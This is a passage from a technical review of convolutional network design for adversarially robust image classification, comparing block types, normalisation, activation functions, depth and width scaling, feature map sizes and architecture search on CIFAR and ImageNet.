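Pre-activation puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. No ReLU then follows the addition of $x$, so the shortcuts can carry $x$ unchanged through a whole stage. Huang and colleagues found that pre-activation made networks with the basic block substantially more robust but made little difference with the bottleneck block. They plotted only robust accuracy for this comparison, so the effect on clean accuracy is unclear. Wide residual networks, the usual baseline, already use pre-activation, so the finding supports keeping it but doesn't improve on that baseline.

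The bottleneck block was less robust than the basic block in small networks and more robust in large ones. At the size of WRN-70-16, using the bottleneck block instead of the basic block raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, it raised both clean and PGD-20 accuracy by 2.3 points.

An inverted bottleneck, which widens the channels in the middle of the block instead of narrowing them, was not the best choice at any size. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports a similar result on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Adding inverted bottlenecks to a modified ResNet-50 lowered robust accuracy from 35.5% to 33.3% and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 66.0%, although the test used only 1,000 images.

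Grouping the bottleneck's 3×3 convolution, as ResNeXt does, made little difference. With four groups, the largest CIFAR-10 network kept its clean accuracy of 85.47%, while its PGD-20 accuracy went from 57.49% to 57.50% and its CW-40 accuracy rose by 0.5 points. On CIFAR-100, PGD-20 accuracy fell by 0.45 points. ResNeXt-29 made fewer errors than WRN-28-10 after normal training, but grouping alone doesn't seem to give an adversarially trained network a comparable advantage.

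Grouping the convolutions in the basic block made the network slightly less robust. In the supplement, Huang and colleagues varied the number of groups from 1 to 40 in a small network, and PGD-20 accuracy stayed between about 55.4% and 56.0%. A likely reason for the drop is that the basic block has no 1×1 convolutions to mix the groups. If both of its 3×3 convolutions use the same groups, information can't pass between groups until the next stage.

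Hierarchical convolution also splits the channels into sets, but connects them in a chain. Each convolution $K_i$ after the first receives its own channels $x_i$ plus the output of the convolution before it:

$$y_i = K_i(x_i + y_{i-1})$$

Part of the signal therefore passes through several 3×3 convolutions within one block, and each convolution extends the receptive field by one position on every side. With eight sets, this change raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.8 points on clean images and by 2.0 points under the PGD-20 attack.

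The larger area alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Huang and colleagues also tried all 64 combinations of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 filters across the three stages, and larger filters did not generally improve robustness on 32×32 images. The extra layers in the chain may matter more, but nobody has separated the two effects.

### Reweighting the channels

A squeeze-and-excitation module lets the network turn whole channels up or down for each image. It averages every channel over all positions and feeds the averages $z$ to a tiny two-layer network, which returns one factor between 0 and 1 for each channel:

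$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \text{output}_c = s_c\,u_c$$

Here $u_c$ is channel $c$ of the block's computation. The tiny network has $C/r$ hidden units, where $C$ is the number of channels and $r$ is the reduction ratio, so with 640 channels and $r=16$ it has 40.

These modules usually help in normal training. In Huang and colleagues' large bottleneck network, the standard version with $r=16$ lowered clean accuracy from 85.47% to 84.56% and PGD-20 accuracy from 57.49% to 56.87%. They suspected that the module suppressed or amplified some channels too much, so they added a shortcut around it:

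$$\text{output}_c = u_c + s_c\,u_c = (1+s_c)\,u_c$$

The factor now lies between 1 and 2. If the module returns 0.1 for one channel and 0.9 for another, the standard version multiplies the second channel by nine times as much as the first, while the version with the shortcut multiplies it by only 1.7 times as much. With this shortcut and $r=16$, clean accuracy was 85.75% and PGD-20 accuracy was 57.86%, both slightly higher than without a module.

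### The combined block

Huang and colleagues call their block RobustResBlock. It is a bottleneck with pre-activation, grouped and hierarchical convolutions, and squeeze-and-excitation with the extra shortcut. They built it one change at a time in their largest network. Every version uses pre-activation and has between 262 and 270 million weights.

| Block | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-10 CW-40 (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 (%) |
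|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (WRN-70-16) | 85.51 | 56.78 | 54.52 | 56.93 | 29.76 |
| Bottleneck | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 | 59.24 | 32.08 |
| + grouped convolution | 85.47 | 57.50 | 55.53 | 59.27 | 31.63 |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29 | 59.48 | 56.94 | 59.32 | 33.46 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation with shortcut | 86.55 | 60.48 | 57.78 | 60.22 | 33.88 |

The complete block gains 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 3.7 points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, and 3.3 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. None of the four steps lowers clean accuracy by more than 0.04 points on either dataset. Huang and colleagues also report that the new block outperforms wide residual networks by about 3 points under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test than PGD-20 or CW-40.

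This architecture change therefore raises clean accuracy, which shows that a more robust block does not have to sacrifice it. The change is also unlikely to be a move along the old trade-off curve, since both accuracies rose while $\beta$ stayed at 6. But the gain in clean accuracy is small compared with the loss from robust training. The best version reaches 86.55%, still more than 9 points below the 96.0% of a normally trained WRN-28-10.

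The table is less reliable for judging which ingredient matters most. The bottleneck accounts for most of the gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but none of it on CIFAR-10, where hierarchical convolution contributes most. Each figure also depends on the order in which the ingredients were added, so hierarchical convolution might add more or less to a block that already had squeeze-and-excitation.

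### Does plain squeeze-and-excitation hurt?

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, came to the opposite conclusion about the standard module. On ImageNet it raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 1.8 points and its accuracy under a 4/255 attack by 2.1. They noted that Huang and colleagues had tested the standard module only at $r=16$, while they themselves had used $r=4$, and suggested that the ratio explained the difference. To check, they varied it in a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10:

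| Reduction ratio | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 83.82 | 52.64 | 48.38 |
| 2 | 86.95 | 53.48 | 49.14 |
| 4 | 86.75 | 53.52 | 49.13 |
| 8 | 86.48 | 53.39 | 49.11 |
| 16 | 84.97 | 53.04 | 48.89 |
| 32 | 83.61 | 52.24 | 48.20 |
| 64 | 82.90 | 51.43 | 47.44 |

The module lowers both clean and robust accuracy at a ratio of 64, but at a ratio of 2 it adds 3.1 points of clean accuracy, three times as much as RobustResBlock adds in the larger network. High ratios may fail because they leave too few hidden units. The first stage of WRN-22-10 has 160 channels, so a ratio of 64 leaves two hidden units to compute 160 factors.

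The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because at $r=16$ the module still helped Peng and colleagues' network and hurt the one Huang and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues' network was also wider, so the same ratio gave its modules more hidden units, which should have made them work better. The module's position doesn't explain the difference either. Peng and colleagues placed it directly after a 3×3 convolution, and when Huang and colleagues tried that position, it still lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and PGD-20 accuracy by 0.4.

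The experiments also differ in network and training method. Peng and colleagues' baseline figures match plain adversarial training of a basic-block network with 27 million weights, while Huang and colleagues used TRADES to train a bottleneck network ten times as large. The conflicting effects at $r=16$ are only about half a point of robust accuracy in each direction, so details of the training could reverse them.

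Part of the benefit at low ratios could come from the added weights. The module has about $2C^2/r$ weights, or $C^2$ at $r=2$, compared with $9C^2$ in a 3×3 convolution. That is a modest addition for 3 points of clean accuracy, so a low ratio looks like the better first choice for a network like WRN-22-10. Peng and colleagues consider the extra shortcut unnecessary, but comparing the module with and without it, at the same low ratio and in the same network, would settle that more directly.

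### Smooth activation functions

ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that this jump harms adversarial training more than normal training, because adversarial training uses gradients both to find perturbations and to update the weights.

The argument was tested with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network computed its output with ReLU, but some gradient calculations used the slope of Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, instead of ReLU's own. Robust accuracy is measured under a 200-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

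| Where they used the smooth gradient | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Finding perturbations | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Using better gradients in the attack made training harder, which slightly lowered clean accuracy, but using them to update the weights more than made up for that drop. Replacing ReLU completely had a larger effect. With SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, the network reached 69.7% clean and 42.3% robust accuracy.

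SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Cihang Xie and colleagues built SmoothReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 69.4% clean accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy. When they changed a setting in ELU, another common activation, that makes its slope change abruptly at zero, robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points. A variant of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost at most half a point.

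This is good evidence that smoothness helps on ImageNet, but their training attack took only one step. A single step depends entirely on the gradient at one point, so this setup may exaggerate the benefit. Their short test on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, gave mixed results. Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points at similar clean accuracy, while SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. SiLU's training error was also 4.1 points higher, which suggests underfitting rather than overfitting.

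Huang and colleagues traced part of this inconsistency to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Smooth activations worked well only when the learned scale and shift of batch normalisation were exempt from the penalty. This is plausibly because SiLU, unlike ReLU, changes shape with the scale of its input. ReLU maps inputs of 2 and −2 to 2 and 0, while SiLU maps them to 1.76 and −0.24. If weight decay shrinks those inputs to 0.2 and −0.2, ReLU gives 0.2 and 0, the same pattern, but SiLU gives 0.11 and −0.09. At this scale SiLU roughly halves its input, so a network of such functions is close to linear.

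Even when Huang and colleagues exempted the batch-normalisation parameters from weight decay and tuned the decay for each activation function, ReLU was at least as robust in most of their networks after 100 epochs of training. SiLU was more robust only when they trained for 400 epochs with larger batches and averaged the weights over time. They kept ReLU in RobustResBlock. Peng and colleagues replied that exempting those parameters is the correct way to apply weight decay, and recommended SiLU. In their experiment isolating the activation function, SiLU raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and accuracy under a 4/255 attack by 3.5 points. That experiment used ImageNet, so it doesn't contradict what Huang and colleagues found on CIFAR.

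In a newer CIFAR-10 comparison, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained a modified ResNet-18 with each of eleven activation functions. Their results favour ReLU. At a fixed learning rate, ReLU had 77.08% clean and 67.96% robust accuracy, while SiLU had 81.72% and 38.85%. No function beat ReLU on both measures.

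These robust accuracies are weak evidence, however. Dang and colleagues used a one-step attack and then added random noise to the attacked images, which disrupts the perturbation. An attacker who knew about the noise could allow for it. ReLU's robust accuracy fell to 50.67% when they changed only the learning-rate schedule, and with that schedule Softplus scored 8 points higher than ReLU. Other figures look wrong. Dang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.26% for a normally trained ResNet-18, close to the best on record for any network, and one of their robust networks scores 77% under PGD but only 66% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a properly measured robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images.

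For CIFAR networks, the better evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose results show that the choice of activation depends on the training recipe. Smoothness itself doesn't seem to reduce clean accuracy. In Cihang Xie and colleagues' experiments, the smooth functions that improved robustness left clean accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

### Batch normalisation

Under normal training, batch normalisation does trade some robustness for clean accuracy. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 either with batch normalisation or with an initialisation that makes it unnecessary. Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.9% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 20.3% to 14.9%. The attack limit was 0.03 on images rescaled to unit variance, which probably corresponds to only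 about 2/255 in ordinary pixel values.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found a larger effect in a ResNet-50. Adding batch normalisation raised its clean accuracy from 92.15% to 95.60% but cut its accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 49.33% to 36.37%. They also tested three alternatives that compute statistics within each image rather than across the batch. Layer normalisation uses all channels together, instance normalisation uses each channel separately, and group normalisation uses a few channels at a time. All three made the network more vulnerable. Group normalisation cut accuracy under an l2 attack of 0.25 from 29.24% to 6.43% while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged (92.61%), so the extra vulnerability doesn't always come with much higher clean accuracy.

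Benz and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes it easier to learn the non-robust features that Tsipras and colleagues described. Such features can still contribute to robustness, though. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adversarially retrained only the batch-normalisation layers of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, and the network gained moderate robustness. When they trained only those layers from scratch and left all other weights random, the network gained almost none.

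Another explanation is that normalisation magnifies small differences. If a channel has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across a batch, dividing by it enlarges differences a hundredfold, including any that an attacker has added. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that this effect can compound across layers, so that for some weights the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation grows exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix can enlarge its input.

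The proof compares two nearly identical batches. One has no variation in a certain direction, and the other has a trace of it. Normalisation enlarges the trace at each layer until it is as strong as the rest of the signal, while the batch without it still has none. The theorem covers a worst case, in which the weights are chosen to produce this effect and the statistics are computed from the current batch. A CIFAR classifier uses stored statistics at test time, which an attacker can't change. The theorem therefore shows how normalisation could make a network unstable, but not how unstable a trained network is.

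Under adversarial training, most of this disadvantage seems to disappear. Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of normalisation in otherwise identical networks, with AutoAttack as the test of robustness:

| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 robust (%) | Tiny ImageNet clean (%) | Tiny ImageNet robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 85.11 | 51.43 | 55.77 | 25.35 | 42.09 | 16.25 |
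| Group | 85.28 | 51.23 | 56.60 | 25.09 | 30.99 | 13.01 |
| Instance | 85.34 | 49.34 | 56.56 | 22.68 | 17.25 | 8.18 |

They conclude that batch normalisation is the best of the three. It wins clearly on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR it leads group normalisation by only 0.2 to 0.3 points of robust accuracy and has slightly lower clean accuracy. All three networks use some form of normalisation, so the comparison can't show what would happen without any.

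When training mixes clean and adversarial images, the two kinds produce different channel averages and spreads, so normalisation statistics computed from the mixture fit neither. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that, in ImageNet networks with batch normalisation, removing the clean images from training raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points. Using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images also helped, but at test time there is no label to show which layers an image needs.

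In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the batch normalisation layers and standardised each filter's weights instead. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255 with equal weight on clean and adversarial images. Removing batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 59.28% to 74.06% and accuracy under PGD from 13.57% to 23.56%. It also reduced the clean accuracy lost to robust training from 16.8 points to 2.0.

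On that evidence, batch normalisation accounts for most of the clean accuracy that one network lost under one training method. The result may not carry over to CIFAR, where batch normalisation seems to handle mixtures of clean and adversarial images much better. Tsipras and colleagues trained on mixed batches there and found an ordinary trade-off without a collapse. Training a wide residual network without normalisation on the same CIFAR mixture would show whether normalisation causes any of the remaining loss.

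## Experiments on depth, width, resolution and automated search

The block is only part of a network's design. The designer also chooses how many blocks each stage has, how many channels they use and how large the maps are. The usual way to enlarge a wide residual network is to deepen and widen all three stages equally, but under adversarial training this achieves little. Shihua Huang and colleagues, who designed RobustResBlock, trained four sizes on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at $\beta=6$ and tested them with AutoAttack:

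| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62 | 51.66 |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 84.93 | 51.97 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 85.22 | 52.63 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 85.51 | 52.80 |

WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10, but its clean accuracy is only 0.9 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.1 points higher.

### Width and stability

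A network is robust on an image if its answer is right and no allowed perturbation changes it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the second condition separately. Their perturbation stability is the share of test images on which an attack fails to change the network's answer, right or wrong. They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked them with 20-step PGD:

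| β | Width factor | Clean (%) | Stable (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13 | 74.63 | 47.02 |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97 | 73.77 | 55.43 |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At a fixed $\beta$, wider networks have higher clean accuracy, but their predictions are less stable. Increasing the width factor from 1 to 5 at $\beta=6$ raises clean accuracy enough to outweigh the loss of stability, and robust accuracy rises by 6.6 points. From 5 to 10, the gain in clean accuracy and the loss of stability roughly cancel.

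Wider networks need a larger $\beta$ to reach their best robust accuracy, which peaked at $\beta=9$ for a width factor of 1, at 12 for 5 and at 18 for 10. In the widest network, raising $\beta$ from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Comparing networks at equal clean accuracy is fairer than comparing them at equal $\beta$. At 82.8% clean accuracy, the network with width factor 5 had a robust accuracy of 55.3% ($\beta=9$) and the one with width factor 10 had 56.0% ($\beta=15$). Extra width seems to improve the trade-off curve, but by less than a point of robust accuracy for about four times as many weights.

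Boxi Wu and colleagues also tried a version of plain adversarial training that puts extra weight on the increase in loss caused by the attack. Doubling this weight raised the widest network's PGD accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.62% to 85.41%. Few architecture changes improve robustness that much, so a wide network that seems not very robust may have been trained with the wrong settings.

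To explain the instability, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$ in a network with $H$ layers of width $m$. The proof covers fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. This upper bound doesn't prove that wider networks are less smooth, but the gradients they measured during training were larger in wider networks.

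This does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes a large network. The law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, and training may end far from that limit.

### A smaller last stage

Wide residual networks double their channels whenever the feature maps shrink, so most of the weights are in the last stage (76% of 46 million in WRN-34-10). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether that stage needs so many. They gave each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training.

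Some networks with about 20 million weights were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by about 6 points among the smaller networks. The five most robust networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 22 million weights and stages of 9, 7 and 1 blocks. WRN-34-10, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th.

Narrowing the last stage worked just as well. With width factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network had 17 million weights and used over a quarter less computation than WRN-34-10. It reached 87.00% clean accuracy and 54.99% PGD accuracy, compared with about 52% PGD accuracy for WRN-34-10. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy. Removing the last stage completely lowered it by about 2 points, so the network still needs some capacity there.

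Hanxun Huang and colleagues then doubled these widths to 20, 20 and 8 and called the result WRN-34-R. It has almost the same number of weights as WRN-34-12. In this table, robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, at the best checkpoint:

| Training | WRN-34-12 clean (%) | WRN-34-12 robust (%) | WRN-34-R clean (%) | WRN-34-R robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.20 | 49.18 | 87.85 | 50.03 |
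| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.59 | 51.83 | 86.02 | 53.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images | 90.36 | 60.96 | 90.56 | 61.56 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 60.64 | 24.42 | 61.33 | 25.20 |

WRN-34-R has higher clean accuracy and robustness in every row, but it needs more computation. A convolution applies each weight at every position of its map, so a weight in the first stage acts at 1,024 positions and one in the last stage at only 64. Moving weights to earlier stages therefore increases computation. According to Shihua Huang and colleagues, WRN-34-R takes 19.1 billion multiply-adds per image, twice as many as WRN-34-12. The 17-million-weight version is stronger evidence for a small last stage, because it improves on its baseline with fewer weights and less computation.

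Hanxun Huang's group explains the result through the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights, they prove that the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_j \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where $h_j$ is the number of neurons in layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. They derive a similar bound for convolutions. If $\sigma_j$ is 0.05 and every layer has 100 neurons, each factor is 1. With 400 neurons each factor is 2, so over ten layers the bound rises from 1 to 1,024.

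That example depends on keeping $\sigma_j$ fixed. Wider layers usually start training with smaller weights, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, so the width cancels out of the formula. The bound also gives no special role to the last stage. When Hanxun Huang and colleagues measured trained networks, narrowing the first stage made its own blocks smoother but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network smoother but not more robust. Only narrowing the last stage improved both smoothness and robustness, possibly because that stage is closest to the output. The Lipschitz constant therefore helps explain why narrowing the last stage worked, but it would not have been enough to predict which stage to narrow.

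### Scaling depth and width together

Hanxun Huang's group tried reducing depth and width together, using 25 combinations of their best settings for each, but none made the network more robust than narrowing the last stage alone did.

Shihua Huang and colleagues searched more widely, using TRADES at $\beta=6$ to train 343 networks with 2 to 11 blocks in each stage and 512 networks with width factors from 4 to 20. Robust accuracy did not correlate substantially with total depth or total width, but it did depend on how depth and width were distributed among the stages. The best networks had few blocks and few channels in the last stage and were widest in the second. On average, their blocks were in the ratio 2:2:1 and their width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

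With these ratios fixed, they varied the balance between depth and width at constant computation:

$$r = \frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks} + \text{total of the width factors}}$$

Robust accuracy rose until $r$ reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The resulting recipe is called RobustScaling. Its smallest network, RobustResNet-A1, has stages of 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so $r = 35/(35+15) = 0.7$. WRN-28-10 has only 12 blocks and width factors totaling 30, so its $r$ is 0.29. The 0.7 value is meaningful only within this family of networks, because $r$ adds block counts to multiples of a channel count.

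With A1's settings, the three stages of a wide residual network with basic blocks have 80, 224 and 192 channels, compared with 160, 320 and 640 in WRN-28-10. The last stage's share of the computation falls from a third to about 6%, while the second stage accounts for more than 60%.

The RobustResNets combine this layout with RobustResBlock. The table compares two of them with two wide residual networks that need almost the same computation, measured in billions of multiply-adds per image. All four networks were trained with TRADES, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

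| Network | Weights (millions) | Computation | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 84.62 | 51.66 | 56.30 | 25.26 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 85.46 | 54.42 | 59.34 | 26.75 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51 | 52.80 | 56.93 | 26.12 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10 | 56.29 | 61.66 | 29.00 |

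On CIFAR-10, A1 improves on its counterpart by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in robust accuracy, and A4 improves on its own counterpart by 1.6 and 3.5 points. Each has about half as many weights as its counterpart. A1 also has nearly the same clean accuracy as WRN-70-16 and 1.6 points higher robust accuracy, with a fourteenth of the weights.

These gains come from the block and the layout together. Shihua Huang and colleagues estimate that the block alone adds about 3 points under AutoAttack, the layout alone about 2.5, and the two together 3.5 or a little more. The benefits therefore overlap a great deal, possibly because both changes send the signal through more convolutions in a row. At the largest network size, the complete block with the standard WRN-70-16 layout reaches 86.55% clean and 60.48% PGD accuracy, while A4 reaches 87.10% and 60.26% with the same computation.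 At that size, the new layout adds half a point of clean accuracy and nearly halves the number of weights, but it no longer makes the network more robust.

The advantage also shrinks with better training. With a longer schedule, averaged weights and stronger data augmentation, A1 reached 59.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.9 points above the published result for WRN-28-10 with similar augmentation (57.50%). A4 reached 61.10%, 1.0 point above the corresponding result for WRN-70-16 (60.07%).

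### The width-to-depth ratio

RobustScaling applies only to networks with three stages. Peng and colleagues proposed a looser rule for any number of stages. Its width-to-depth ratio is the number of channels in a stage's 3×3 convolutions divided by the number of blocks in that stage, averaged over every stage except the last, which should be small anyway.

One study adversarially trained randomly generated networks of about the size of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose, although ratios near zero made training unstable. Ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 were common to the best tenth of networks at every attack strength. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, and changing its depth and width to fit this range, with almost the same number of weights, raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy under a 4/255 attack by 3.3 points.

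WRN-28-10 is much further from the range, with a ratio of $(160/4 + 320/4)/2 = 60$. A wide residual network with A1's layout has a ratio of $(80/14 + 224/14)/2 \approx 10.9$, which is inside the range. Two groups using different datasets arrived at similar proportions, which is better evidence for deep, narrow networks than either result alone.

For CIFAR, Peng and colleagues report the new ratio only in combination with a wider first layer, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU. The table lists their combined effect on CIFAR-10, with robustness measured by AutoAttack.

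| Baseline | Training | Change in clean (points) | Change in robust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial | +0.08 | +3.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | −0.57 | +0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million synthetic images | +0.71 | +3.45 |
| WRN-70-16 | Adversarial | +0.46 | +1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | +0.34 | +1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | +0.02 | +0.38 |

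The last row compares only one pair of networks, WRN-70-16 and RaWRN-70-16 from the leaderboard, whose robust accuracies are 70.69% and 71.07%. The changes may have helped the large network less and less because more data and longer training had already corrected some of the same weaknesses. But WRN-28-10 kept its full gain with a million synthetic images, so extra data doesn't always make the architecture less important. Clean accuracy hardly changes in most rows, though it fell by 1.4 points for the modified WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 under plain adversarial training.

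### Larger feature maps

The results on stages all favour doing more of the computation before the maps shrink. A more direct way to do this is to shrink the maps later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, using ResNet-18, whose four stages normally use maps of 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 positions. Each reduction comes from a convolution with a stride of 2, so the filter moves two positions at a time. They changed the stride at the start of the second stage to 1, so the maps became 32×32, 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8.

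With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 2.02 points, from 84.15% to 86.17%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.11 points, from 48.72% to 49.83%. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 1.57 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.53 points. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.34 and 1.88 points, respectively.

The change adds no weights, but it adds a lot of computation. The first stage of ResNet-18 has four convolutions from 64 channels to 64 channels, so it takes $4\cdot 9\cdot 64^2\cdot 1024$, or 151 million, multiply-adds. Each later stage takes about 134 million and the initial convolution 2 million. The larger maps have four times as many positions in the last three stages:

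$$\text{before: } 2 + 151 + 3\cdot 134 = 555 \text{ million} \qquad \text{after: } 2 + 151 + 4\cdot 3\cdot 134 = 1761 \text{ million}$$

The modified network therefore needs 3.2 times as much computation. Giving the original ResNet-18 about 1.8 times as many channels would require about the same amount, so comparing the two would show whether larger maps or more channels are the better use of the extra computation.

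Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the network's averaging over each final map. If a perturbation shifts every position by an independent random amount with mean zero, most of the shifts cancel, and averaging over 64 positions instead of 16 halves what remains. This argument fits random noise better than AutoAttack, because an attacker doesn't choose shifts at random, and averaging removes nothing if all positions shift in the same direction.

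Their experiments give the idea some support. When the network took the maximum of each map instead of the average, enlarging the maps lowered both clean and robust accuracy slightly. Even with averaging, larger maps didn't always help. With TRADES, final maps of 16×16 gave a clean accuracy of 82.65%, about the same as the original 82.56%. Xu and colleagues point out that such a network doesn't combine information from the whole image until its 16th layer.

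Wide residual networks already end with 8×8 maps, so this change offers them nothing new. It may explain part of their advantage over ResNet-18.

### Automated search

Neural architecture search leaves some design choices to an algorithm. Most methods search for a small cell, a pattern of operations and connections that the designer repeats to build the network. DARTS, a common starting point, places every candidate operation on each connection and gives each operation an adjustable strength. Gradient descent tunes these strengths along with the network's weights, and the final cell keeps the strongest operations.

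Searches for robust networks differ in what they optimise. As *HERCULES* (2026) describes, RobNet takes candidates from one large shared network, adversarially trains them for a few more epochs and compares their accuracy under attack. RACL adds a penalty based on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. AdvRush favours networks whose loss changes smoothly around each image.

Shihua Huang and colleagues trained all three networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Each is close to WRN-28-10 in size and takes about 5 billion multiply-adds per image.

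| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62 | 51.66 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 84.57 | 47.48 |
| RACL | 32.5 | 83.91 | 51.37 |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 84.95 | 52.90 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 85.46 | 54.42 |

Only AdvRush beats the wide residual network, by 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. RobNet's robust accuracy is 4.2 points lower than the wide residual network's. The test may be somewhat unfair to RACL and AdvRush, because Shihua Huang's group reached this size by repeating and widening the published cells. A search at full size might have chosen different cells.

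RobustResNet-A1 also benefits from its layout, which these searches leave to the designer. Hanxun Huang's group shrank the last stage of a network that DARTS had found and cut its weights from 6.6 million to 2.5 million. PGD accuracy rose from 54.23% to 55.01%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.55% to 85.79%. However, hand-made rules do not always outperform automated search. Peng and colleagues report 84.65% clean and 52.08% robust accuracy for AdvRush, compared with 82.27% and 51.71% for their own modified WRN-22-10, which is somewhat smaller.

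*Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a search method that aims to protect clean accuracy. The method keeps an existing network and attaches a searched cell to each stage, adding the cell's output to the stage's own. The search minimises the loss on attacked images, subject to the constraint that the enlarged network's loss on clean images is no higher than the original's. An optional penalty limits the extra computation.

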